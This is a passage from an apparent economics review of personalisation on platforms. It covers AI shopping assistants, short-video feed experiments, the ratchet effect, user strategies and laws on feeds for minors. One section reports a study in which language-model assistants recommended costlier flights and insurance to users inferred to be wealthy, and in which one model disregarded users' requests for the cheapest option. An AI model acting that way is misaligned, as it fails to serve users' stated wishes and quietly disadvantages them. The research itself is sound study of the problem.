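
The platform can match someone with the right seller if it knows only how that person ranks the sellers. Data on how much the person would pay lets a seller charge them more. Bergemann and Bonatti find that consumers are better off if the platform can sort them only into groups whose members rank the sellers in the same order. Members of a group then keep an information rent, because sellers cannot tell which of them would pay most.

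### AI assistants that infer what users can afford

An assistant that works for the buyer has no product to sell and no advertiser to please. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such assistants still recommend more expensive options to people who seem wealthy. In about 325,000 trials, 13 language models had to recommend flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes in computer science.

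The experiment used 32 fictional users, half of them wealthy and half in financial trouble. They also differed in employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, in every possible combination. Each assistant chose from a fixed list of 200 options with fixed prices. Depending on the trial, it could look up facts about the user, could read their emails, or had no information about them. The requests did not reveal the user's wealth. In one, the user said only that they had a meeting in Chicago.

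Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to poorer ones in every area where the model's answers were reliable enough to include. The table shows the average difference for three of them.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
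| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

Asking for the cheapest flight reduced the difference to about $20 for two of these models but did not help at all with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones who made the same request. The models' responses rarely included any mention of weighing cost against anything else. A price limit worked better than asking for the cheapest flight, bringing the difference close to zero for most of the more capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

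The static baseline is an assistant that knew nothing about its user. Compared with this baseline, an assistant that knew the user recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones. The insurance it recommended cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and $14 a month less for poorer ones, though the $14 reduction was too small to distinguish from zero.

Users could not easily hide their wealth. When the assistants had to infer users' wealth from a full inbox, the difference in flight prices was about a third as large as when they could look it up. The difference was sometimes larger when they could open only two emails, because they chose the financial ones. Blocking access to financial details in the user's profile removed most of the difference. Blocking other details did not, and could increase it. For instance, when GPT-5.5 could not see users' employment,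 the difference in its insurance recommendations grew from $122 to $171 a month.

Priyanshu and colleagues measured prices, not welfare, so most of these results do not show that anyone was worse off. Wealthy travellers may well prefer a more comfortable seat, and poorer travellers may be glad of a cheaper one. Wealth was also probably easier for the assistants to notice than it would be among real people, because they had only two levels to distinguish. The evidence of harm is strongest where users asked for the cheapest option and did not get it.

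Nobody in the experiment earned anything from the more expensive recommendations, so they were not exploitative in the sense used here. The assistants recommended more expensive options to people who could afford them, even without the secret instructions to promote an option that Jiang and colleagues gave the assistants in their tests. A company that took a commission on each booking would profit from this tendency without having to create it, and would have little reason to correct it.

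### How sellers respond to buyers' assistants

An assistant that serves its user faithfully may still save them less than it first appears, because sellers can change their prices. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers advertised a low daily rate and made up the difference with two fees, one for returning the car with too little fuel and one for a preselected extra that an assistant could cancel online.

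Assistants could make customers without them worse off. Customers who pay hidden fees subsidise those who avoid them, as naive bank customers did through overdraft fees. If assistants help half of customers avoid a fee, sellers may raise the daily rental rate for everyone. Customers without assistants would then pay both the higher rate and the fee. In a forecast based on fixed rules of behaviour, their extra cost was $3.60 per rental day.

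Huang and Xiao simulated 30 car-rental markets, each with and without assistants for renters, and with sellers who either could or could not adapt. Renters with assistants spent $13.70 less per day when sellers could not adapt and $8.70 less when they could. Of that $8.70, $5 came from lower bills and $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and had to take taxis. Sellers can win back the savings on bills by changing their prices, but they have little reason to undo the savings on taxis.

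The simulation did not find the feared increase in costs for renters without assistants. Sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 but also cut their fees, which benefited these renters. Their spending rose by an average of $0.38 a day, which is within the margin of error of $0.94. Spending had appeared to rise by $1.71 in the first 10 markets, but there was no sign of a rise in the next 20. Prices were still changing when the simulation ended, so these figures describe a period of adjustment.

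The simulated renters also read the rental terms much more often than real customers do. They read them on over 80% of days, whereas in field studies at most 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement. Their usual mistake was to read about the fee but not cancel the extra in time. Most real customers never learn of such fees, so sellers might have more reason to keep them. The result for people without assistants also varied with which models played the sellers and how much the sellers relied on fees when the assistants were introduced.

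In Huang and Xiao, sellers could not see which renters had an assistant, so any fee they cut for assisted renters they also cut for everyone else. A seller that learned to recognise unassisted customers could keep charging the fees only to them.

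## Experiments that remove or disturb personalisation

The Wayfair and Netflix experiments tested personalisation where it is most likely to help users. Critics worry more about short-video feeds that earn money from engagement, but most experiments on these feeds are small. The largest followed 200,000 people and was originally intended to encourage them to go to sleep.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

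In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these clips to a random 10% of its users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

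Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed amount to the reminder clips' scores, which moved them up the ranking. Once a clip had appeared in someone's feed, the platform stopped promoting the clips to that person. The campaign therefore directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user sees in a day. About 18% of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2% of the other group.

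During the campaign, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more than the other group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Its night use was still 6.9% higher in the following week and 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Its total use stayed just under 1% higher for six weeks, and then there was no clear difference.

Only about a sixth of the campaign group received a clip because of the campaign, so the effect on these people must have been about six times the average for the whole group. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's night use rose by 93% during the campaign, and acknowledge that the effects are unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

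### How one clip could retrain the algorithm

Luo and colleagues explain the result as "forced exploration". An algorithm that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities shows them few celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence of its mistake. The campaign showed people a clip the algorithm would otherwise have left out, and their response revealed an interest it had underestimated. A forward-looking algorithm might run such a test on purpose.

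In their model, a user has an ideal share of celebrity videos and watches less the further the feed is from that share. The platform shows the share it believes is ideal. It changes the feed only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, which may include retraining the algorithm.

Suppose the ideal share is 60% but the platform estimates it at 20%. Let viewing equal 1 − (ideal share − share shown)², and let each change to the feed reduce the platform's payoff by 0.04. The platform then changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than 20 percentage points, because 0.2² = 0.04.

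- **Ordinary viewing:** the platform gives the new evidence a weight of 25%, so its estimate moves a quarter of the way to the truth, from 20% to 30%. It leaves the feed alone, and viewing stays at 0.84.
- **Campaign:** the new evidence is more informative and gets a weight of 75%, so the estimate moves to 50%. The platform changes the feed, and viewing rises to 0.99 and stays there after the campaign.

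The effect lasted for weeks, and the feed changed well beyond celebrity videos. If the clips had merely been a novelty, one would expect people to watch them and then lose interest. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations for games was 3.9% higher in the campaign group than in the other group, and the share for books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

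People's willingness to watch recommended videos rose by similar amounts in related and unrelated categories. This suggests that the clips did not work mainly as advertisements for celebrities, which should have had more effect in related categories. The campaign group also did not watch more live streams, which are outside the short-video feed, though it might have done so if the clips had made people like the platform more in general.

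Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among people who already saw a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the algorithm's predictions about them would be least certain. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between this group and the group that saw the most celebrity videos are not statistically significant.

The extra viewing could also have come before the change in the feed. If the clips kept people awake for some other reason, the algorithm would have learned from what they watched at 3 a.m. and changed the feed accordingly.

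### Better matching or harm?

If the algorithm did discover a neglected interest, the campaign corrected a mistake in the platform's estimate of users' tastes, and users may have benefited. They watched a larger share of what the algorithm recommended and kept returning to watch more.

But the increase was largest at hours when the platform was telling people to sleep. The algorithm may have learned what people enjoy or what keeps a tired person scrolling, and viewing data do not show which. The campaign was meant to help people, but the new feed may even have been exploitative in the sense used here, because the platform earns money from engagement. Luo and colleagues did not measure well-being, so they leave the effect on welfare open.

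The reminder may have worked as intended on people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among them, night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group than in the other group, although this difference is only marginally significant. The campaign could therefore have helped people without a late-night habit while harming those who had one.

Both groups had personalised feeds throughout. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when an algorithm learns more about its users, but not whether users would be better off with a static feed.

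### Switching personalisation off

Other experiments come closer to that comparison by asking people to go without personalisation for a while. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports a four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its design matches that of *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, a trial that Gao (2022) registered with about 75 people in each of three groups. One group could use the app only as logged-out guests, another stopped using Douyin, and the third carried on as usual.

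*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment in the EU in which some TikTok users turned personalisation off. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed TikTok users through a normal week and then a week with a less personalised feed. *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* (Gong, Li and Zhang, 2025) studied patience among students at Chinese universities who turned off recommendations in their short-video apps.

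| Experiment | Participants | Time without personalisation | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* | About 225 planned, in three groups | 4 weeks | Less use afterwards, higher reported efficiency |
| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 | 2 weeks | Less problematic use, no measurable effect on mental health |
| *For you vs. for everyone* | 88 | 1 week | Less use, more self-regulation, less enjoyment |
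| Gong and colleagues | About 300 planned in the laboratory and 200 in the field | One session in the laboratory, 4 weeks in the field | Greater patience among men, no change among women |

People who had logged out of Douyin still used it less after the experiment ended. They also rated their efficiency at work or study more highly and had a more negative attitude towards the app. Those who had stopped using Douyin altogether went back to about their old level of use.

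A month without personalisation may have weakened a habit or shown people how much they depended on the algorithm. Or the feed may have been worse when they logged back in, because the platform had learned nothing from their accounts during that time. But the people who stopped using Douyin gave it no new data either, and their later use did not change significantly. The groups were so small that the difference between them could be due to chance.

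A larger trial, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025), may clarify this. Its registered plan was for 250 people in each of the same three groups, with a further four weeks of monitoring after the treatment. The plan in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues) includes asking participants whether the recommendations got worse after the first month. A computer program checks eight times a day whether people in the treatment groups have logged in, and those who follow the rules receive an extra 10 yuan a week. The treatment ended in January 2025, but the registry lists no results. It also lists none for *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025), a trial that encourages people to switch personalisation off.

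### Less use, but also less enjoyment

Participants used TikTok less often and for less time in the week when their feed was less personalised. They felt more in control of their use but enjoyed it less. The study had no separate control group, so some of the change may have come from answering daily surveys and sending in screenshots of their screen time, which could have made participants more aware of their habits.

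These results fit both the view that personalisation improves matching and the view that it makes stopping harder. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows why a drop in use is not enough to determine which effect matters more. In the earlier example, with an impulsive pull of 0.75, the user wanted two items worth 3 each but watched five, each taking time worth 1, and so gained only 1 from the visit.

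Suppose switching personalisation off reduces the pull to 0.5 but also makes the items less valuable. The user now watches three items. If each is worth 2.5, the visit is worth 2, and the user is better off than before. If each is worth only 1.8, the visit is worth 0.6, and the user is worse off. The platform records the same fall in use in both cases.

Measures of well-being might help distinguish these cases, but so far they show little. Masciantonio and Gugushvili found that problematic use was lower without personalisation, but found no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps. In the Douyin experiment, mental health worsened among people who stopped using the app completely. They may have missed entertainment or company that even a feed without personalisation provides.

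These experiments could easily have missed moderate effects. We calculate that a simple comparison between two groups of 75 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.46 standard deviations. If the 612 TikTok users were split evenly, the threshold for that experiment would be about 0.23. Finding no change in cognitive ability or political polarisation on Douyin is therefore weak evidence that personalisation does not affect them.

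Some participants may also have dropped out. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes what appears to be the same trial as Masciantonio and Gugushvili's, but with 700 users. If it is the same trial, about one in eight users is missing from the results. Any who quit because they disliked the impersonal feed would be especially important to include.

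Logging out of Douyin stops personalisation, but it also removes access to features that need an account, such as following people. Losing these features may explain some of the fall in later use.

### Does personalisation make people less patient?

Li, in *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience*, describes two ways a personalised feed could affect patience. The feed removes the need to search for a good video, which could get people used to instant rewards. But it could also improve their mood, which could make them more patient.

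In the laboratory, students browsed short videos for a fixed time, some with recommendations turned off, and then answered questions about whether they preferred money now or later. In the field, about a third of participants turned recommendations off for four weeks. Across these trials, men were more patient without personalised recommendations, while women showed no significant change. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to men's preference for more stimulating videos.

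If this is right, the platform affects part of the type it is trying to learn. People who become less patient may then find it harder to resist the next video. But Gong and colleagues registered the trials in May 2025, two years after finishing them, so it is unclear whether they predicted the difference between men and women. A difference found by comparing subgroups afterwards is more likely to be due to chance. The registry does not link to a paper.

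The larger Douyin trial will also measure patience. Participants will say how much of 10,000 yuan they would leave for a year to earn a 10% bonus, then answer the same question about money they will receive in a year's time. Someone who would leave more of next year's money than of today's has a bias towards the present.

### Watching more than intended

Other studies measure how much more people use digital media than they planned. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) studies an American app that shows a drama in 80 one-minute episodes. Viewers buy tokens to unlock the episodes one at a time, and larger packages cost less per token. Tokens cannot be refunded, so viewers should buy a large package if they plan to watch every episode and a small one if they plan to watch only a few.

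Many viewers bought one small package after another. Bao infers from these purchases that paying viewers planned to watch for 28 minutes on average but watched for 51, and that they spent $5.51 more than they needed to. A newer version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems*, puts the excess viewing at 82.1%.

Bao found that even people who bought the smallest packages between episodes 40 and 70 overspent. By then they knew the drama well, whereas a newer viewer might sensibly buy a small package to try it, then buy more after finding that they liked it.

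Bao argues that short episodes make self-control harder because temptation returns with each new one. Suppose each minute of a drama leaves a viewer 5 points worse off than doing something else, but temptation makes each of the next three minutes seem 10 points better than it is. A one-minute episode then seems to leave them 5 points better off, so they watch it. They face the same temptation before the next episode, and may keep watching for an hour. A ten-minute episode would seem to leave them 20 points worse off, because temptation adds only 30 points to a true loss of 50, so they would never start it.

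The newer version estimates that temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average, up from 6.6 in the 2025 version. Both versions find that longer episodes, default time limits and breaks would make viewers better off.

An older experiment covers a wider range of media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, revisit their 2020 study, which included Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) gives the number of participants as 1,933. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also offered some a tool for limiting their own screen time, and 89% of those offered it used it without being paid to.

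People who had earned money by cutting down continued to use less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The limit tool also reduced use, which suggests that people had been using these services more than they wanted to. Combining the results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 2026 publication repeats this estimate from the same data.

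Habit could also help explain why the sleep reminder had such a lasting effect. People who stayed up later during the campaign may have continued to do so. Luo and colleagues reply that habit should lead people to repeat their old viewing patterns, not change the mix of videos in their feeds. But the algorithm could have learned something new while users also got used to staying up later.

Neither Bao's estimate nor the one by Allcott and colleagues isolates the effect of learning a user's type. In Bao's drama, everyone sees the same episodes in the same order, so people can watch far too much even when the content does not adapt to them. Allcott and colleagues changed payments and time limits but did not change the recommendations. The excess use they found could come from personalisation, notifications, messages from friends or endless feeds.

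### Longer periods, different users and a static feed for everyone

Participants in the switch-off experiments went without personalisation for four weeks at most. That may be long enough for them to notice that their feed has become dull, but not for researchers to find out whether people develop other interests, move to another app or lose a habit for good. The larger Douyin trial records the use of other short-video apps, which would show whether people replaced one personalised feed with another.

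People who have used a personalised feed for years may also respond differently from those who have never had one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by switching a feed algorithm on for people who had been using a chronological feed, and off for people who had been using the algorithmic one. The two changes need not have equal and opposite effects, because people may keep habits or interests they developed while using the algorithm.

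Average effects also don't show who gains and who loses. In the example of steady and tempted users, ending personalisation would help only the tempted users if they were a fifth of the population, and would harm only the steady users if half the population were tempted. To detect this, an experiment would need to identify the two types in advance, and a fifth of a 75-person group is only 15 people.

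Real users seem to differ this much. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of participants, but more than an hour for another 32%. The switch-off experiments do not report separate results for people with strong and weak self-control.

Giving a static feed to a few hundred volunteers is different from giving one to everyone. During the experiments, other users still provided data about which videos were popular, and creators still made videos for personalised feeds. If everyone had the same feed, a creator with a small but devoted audience might struggle to reach it and so start making videos with broader appeal.

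The platform would also have more reason to improve a static feed if everyone used it. At present it may prefer to keep the static feed dull so that people who try it soon switch back. In that case, the experiments exaggerate both how much viewing depends on personalisation and how much enjoyment people would lose without it. But an improved static feed could also be harder to stop watching, because the platform could fill it with bait aimed at everyone.

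## How users respond when they can hide, steer or switch off the learning

Outside experiments, users can mislead a platform about themselves, train it to show them what they want, or turn personalisation off where the platform offers that choice. If they could do this well, a platform that exploited what it learned would soon struggle to learn anything. But these defences require users to understand the platform, think ahead and know their own tastes.

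### Hiding to keep a low price

Users who expect to be worse off once a system learns their type have a reason to prevent it from learning. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The name comes from planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) traces research on the effect to a 1985 analysis by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole.

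Suppose a shop rents each customer two films, one after the other. Half of the customers are keen and value each film at 10 euros, while the rest value each at 6 euros. The shop cannot tell the two groups apart at first, but it records who rents the first film.

| Customers | Price of first film | Price of second film | Shop earns per customer | Each keen customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not look ahead | 10 | 10 for those who rented the first, 6 for the rest | 13 | 0 |
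| Look ahead | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |

If customers don't look ahead, the shop charges 10 euros for the first film, and only keen customers rent it. The shop then knows what to charge each customer for the second. But a keen customer who looks ahead will see that refusing the first film cuts the price of the second by 4 euros. They will rent the first film only if they gain at least 4 euros on it, so the shop can charge them at most 6 euros. At that price everyone rents it, the shop learns nothing, and keen customers keep their information rent.

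Impatience weakens this defence. Keen customers who count a saving on the next film at a quarter of its value will pay up to 9 euros for the first. The shop can then earn 12.50 euros per customer by charging 9 euros for the first film and using who bought it to set prices for the second. Hiding protects keen customers only if they count the later saving at more than half its value. *Purchase history and product personalization* (2021) also finds that the ratchet effect's strength depends on how far ahead consumers look.

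The patient users in our earlier waiting example have even more reason to hide. When they were 10% of users, the platform could find them by making everyone wait 10 minutes once and seeing who stayed. A patient user gains nothing from that first visit whether they stay or leave. If they stay, they face the same wait on the nine later visits and gain nothing from those either. If they leave, they wait only 2 minutes on each later visit and gain the equivalent of 8 minutes each time. If patient users realise this, nobody stays for the test, and the platform loses a visit's revenue without learning anything.

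A firm may therefore prefer to know less about its customers. In *Purchase history and product personalization*, customers reveal their tastes by choosing between versions of a product, and the firm may offer fewer versions to stop itself from exploiting what it would learn. A promise not to exploit the information would also work if customers believed it, but *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* notes that companies quite often change or cancel loyalty schemes. It finds that a seller who cannot commit to future prices may lose all the gains from dynamic pricing, but keeps at least some of them in certain cases, such as when the goods are substitutes.

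Hiding can also have a downside for customers. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* describes a model by Bonatti and Cisternas in which a series of firms see a score based on a customer's past purchases. To lower their scores, customers go without some things they would otherwise have bought.

### Ignoring films you like

Users may also hide their tastes from a platform that isn't trying to exploit them. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry describe a platform that recognises only three types of user: those who watch only horror, only comedy, or both. Users know how the platform learns and choose how to behave in the long run. The platform earns from every click, while users gain from clicking on films they like and lose from clicking on ones they dislike.

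In a simplified version with our own numbers, the platform has ten horror films and ten comedies. One user likes nine of the horror films and eight of the comedies. If they click on everything they like, the platform shows them equal amounts of each genre, and they like 85% of what they see. If they ignore all the comedies, the platform shows them only horror, and they like 90%.

Ignoring comedies helps this user because the platform's types are too crude to describe their tastes. It would not help someone who liked only horror, because honest clicks would already produce the right feed. It also would not help someone who liked the same share of each genre, because they would do no better with one genre than with both.

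The platform also gains from the deception, because users now click on 90% of its recommendations instead of 85%. Cen and colleagues prove that, in their example, the platform never earns less from a strategic user than from a naive one as long as its algorithm stays the same. Users change their behaviour only to see more films they will click on, which is also what the platform wants. In other settings, the result holds only if the platform's and the user's interests are sufficiently aligned. The film rental shop's interests conflicted with those of its keen customers, so their strategy cost it 1 euro per customer.

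The user's strategy can mislead a platform that is considering a change to its algorithm. Suppose the platform is considering removing violent films, which include all ten horror films and the two comedies this user dislikes. It has never seen the user click on a comedy, so it predicts that their clicks will fall to zero. In fact, the user would click on all eight remaining comedies, and their click rate would rise from 90% to 100%. The platform may therefore reject a change that would benefit both it and the user. Cen and colleagues prove that such errors can be large even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can represent nearly any pattern of clicks.

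Adding more types can also reduce the platform's earnings, because users may have to distort their behaviour further to get the feed they want. A user who passes for a horror fan, for example, may resemble one of the new types more closely and get a feed they like less. Tracking something less deliberate than clicks, such as how quickly people scroll, doesn't easily solve the problem, because users who find out may change how they scroll.

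Cen and colleagues recommend making it worthwhile for users to behave honestly. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users have no reason to behave strategically and can count on a minimum level of benefit. The second condition is needed because users would also have no reason to behave strategically on a platform that showed only videos everyone hated. They suggest letting users choose between several algorithms and give meaningful feedback.

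Many people already try to influence their feeds. Cen and colleagues report that over half of users in a laboratory experiment said or showed that they consciously strategise on online platforms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tests whether people adapt their behaviour to what they believe the algorithm will do with it, for example by not clicking on an appealing video to avoid getting more like it.

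Users can also click less to protect their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a person whose opinion after each click is a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended item. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, and the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Someone who starts at −1 and keeps clicking on items at 1 will end up on the other side, at 0.5. If they gradually stop clicking, they return to −1. If they cut back only when their opinion has moved too far, they keep some of the benefit of the content. The model assumes that people drift back to their original opinion when they stop clicking, so it does not show that real users could undo a change of mind this way.

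### Helping the algorithm notice other people

Some users try to change what other people see. Book lovers on TikTok have organised campaigns to interact with work by marginalised authors, because they believe the algorithm suppresses it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) examines when such campaigns can succeed.

In their model, a recommender compresses everyone's ratings into a few common patterns and may lose a pattern that few people share. To use our own numbers, suppose 90 users rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while 10 users do the reverse. The singular value, a standard measure of a pattern's strength, is 9.5 for the majority's pattern and 3.2 for the minority's. If the platform has only enough data to detect patterns with a singular value above 4, it learns nothing about the minority's taste and shows them the popular book.

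Now suppose 20 of the majority rate the niche book 0.8, although it does not interest them. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to 4.4, so the platform detects it and recommends the niche book to the ten people who want it. The 20 helpers still get the popular book because they rated it higher. If they had rated both books 1, the platform could have misclassified them as fans of the niche book.

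Fedorova and her co-authors prove that under suitable conditions, such a campaign improves some users' recommendations without making anyone else's worse. The platform can also benefit, whether it wants accurate recommendations or more engagement, because the campaign provides both. It may therefore have no reason to stop the campaign, even though these users see it as a protest.

To test the idea on real data, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books using records from Goodreads, a website for readers. The model mostly recommended popular books, even to people with niche tastes. They then altered the records to simulate a campaign for ten niche books, joined by 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books. Recommendations for the intended niche readers improved significantly, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed.

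A real campaign would struggle to recruit so many people. In a survey of 100 platform users, Fedorova and colleagues found that 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds, but that number includes people acting alone. Such campaigns also address only a platform's failure to learn about a minority. They do nothing for users whose weaknesses the platform already knows. Someone could also use the same method to promote worthless content.

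### Depending on recommendations

Users can steer a recommender well only if they know what they like, and following its advice may prevent them from finding out. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo study this problem with a recommender that has exactly the same aims as its users.

Before watching a film, people know some of its features, such as its genre, but not others, such as whether it has a surprise ending. The recommender can use ratings from people who have already seen the film to infer how these hidden features affect enjoyment. Even someone who knew their own tastes perfectly would therefore benefit from following its advice. Rafieian and Zuo prove that this benefit eventually grows in proportion to the number of films watched, as long as the hidden features matter.

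But good advice may give the user too little variety to learn from. Suppose someone gets 3 units of enjoyment from a thriller and does not care whether a film is slow. The recommender shows them only slow thrillers. They enjoy every one but cannot tell whether they like thrillers or slow films, so they attribute half their enjoyment to each feature. If they later choose between a fast thriller and a slow drama, they can only guess, and lose 1.5 units on average. Trying one film of each kind would have shown them that they like thrillers.

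Rafieian and Zuo looked for this effect in a simulation based on MovieLens ratings. They chose 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and set aside 20 of those films per person. At each stage, they measured *regret*, the difference between the person's rating of the best of the 20 films and their rating of the one a given method would pick.

The recommender soon had lower regret than simulated users who chose for themselves, even when those users knew their tastes for 50 features in advance. Users with moderately unusual tastes gained most, because average ratings already worked well for mainstream users and the recommender had little relevant data on the most unusual ones.

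Users who always followed the recommender learned less about their own tastes. If they had to choose for themselves at any stage, they did worse than users who had always chosen for themselves. Rafieian and Zuo call this loss *counterfactual regret*.

The paper tests making the recommender unavailable at random, with frequencies ranging from never to always. When it was unavailable 30% of the time, users became almost as good at choosing for themselves as those who never had a recommender, while their regret stayed close to that of users who always had one. Some versions of this policy did better than having no recommender on both measures.

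This is a simulation, so it doesn't show how real people would respond to a recommender that kept disappearing. Rafieian and Zuo also assume that people learn about their tastes only by watching films. A real viewer might also learn from noticing which films the recommender chose, or from talking to friends.

If the effect is real, even a platform that starts out well-meaning could make later exploitation easier by giving good recommendations. Users who have forgotten how to choose without the platform, or never learned, have a worse outside option, so the platform could later treat them worse without losing them.

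### Steering a feed in plain language

A simpler defence is to tell the platform what you want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that accepts requests such as one for films with a similar mood to *Her*, but not about AI. It combines two scores for each item:

score = predicted engagement + weight × fit with the request

Using a language model to judge this fit for every item would be too slow for a large catalogue, so Carroll and his co-authors had the model judge a sample of items and trained a faster system to imitate it. The request can influence which items the recommender initially selects from the whole catalogue, as well as how it orders them.

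Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tested the system. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using both the filters and plain-language requests. The first four rows of the table show their average ratings on a seven-point scale, and the last two show what they did.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
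| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort required | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |
| Recommended films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in the share of interesting films were too small to distinguish from zero. People felt more in control without a detectable loss of engagement, though a study of 19 people could easily miss one.

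Film enthusiasts searching for something to watch are also an easy case, because they have time to reflect and know how to describe films. Someone scrolling through short videos late at night may not think of making a request. The platform also chooses how much weight to give requests. In this study, requests got nearly all the weight, but a platform that earns money from engagement might give them much less.

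Requests could help people resist temptation by letting them say what they want on reflection, such as no political posts after 8 p.m. But they also give the platform more information about the user. Someone who asks for help avoiding gambling videos reveals a weakness that clicks alone might not have shown. The request helps them if the platform honours it, but the platform could also use the information for something else, which would leave them exposed.

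### Will people switch personalisation off?

Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely use controls such as "see less often" buttons, and a Mozilla report that found these controls often have little effect. There appears to be no public figure for how many users of the major video apps turn personalisation off completely.

The trial that Gao and colleagues registered could provide some evidence. Douyin lets people disable personalised recommendations with one click, and the plan was to divide 1,200 of its users into three equal groups. One group would first read that disabling personalisation can reduce overuse, and a week later that it can broaden their sources of information. Another would read the same messages in reverse order, and the third would read unrelated text. Participants would send screenshots to prove which setting they used.

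The researchers calculated that, if about half of people switch off personalisation, the trial could detect a difference of 9.9 percentage points in that share. If only about 5% did, we calculate that it could detect a difference of about 4 points. The researchers also plan to ask people who switch personalisation back on why they did so, and to follow everyone up four weeks after the main survey. The separate registration for a pilot of the same design, *Information Nudge and Its Effects on Douyin's Disabling Personalized Recommendation Algorithm Function* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025), also lists no results.

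Even a large effect would not show whether people were right to switch. Participants in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* used Douyin less after researchers had paid them to go without personalisation for a period. A trial that only gives people information, without paying them, comes closer to showing what they choose.

### Laws on feeds based on profiling

Some governments now require platforms to offer a feed without profiling, or to make such a feed the default for children. Since August 2023, Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. The article does not make this option the default, so users may have to find and select it.

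New York's SAFE for Kids Act instead changes the default for people under 18. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, platforms will need verifiable parental consent before they show a minor an "addictive feed" or send them notifications at night. AM 920 The Answer's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape* reported that the draft rules would have limited children's feeds to posts from accounts they follow unless a parent consented. Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) says the rules cover services for sharing user-generated content if at least 20% of user activity comes from personalised feeds.

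New York released the final rules in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has sued and considers the law a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It wants a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

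In 2024 California passed a similar law, SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. NetChoice challenged this law too. Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024), a commentary hostile to the law, describes the lawsuit. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand, including its restriction on feeds.

A feed of followed accounts still reflects users' tastes, since they chose the accounts, but the platform no longer infers those tastes from how long they watch. The feed therefore differs somewhat from the static policy in the models, which shows everyone the same items. It can also disappoint people who have always relied on recommendations and so follow few accounts.

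### What low take-up does and does not show

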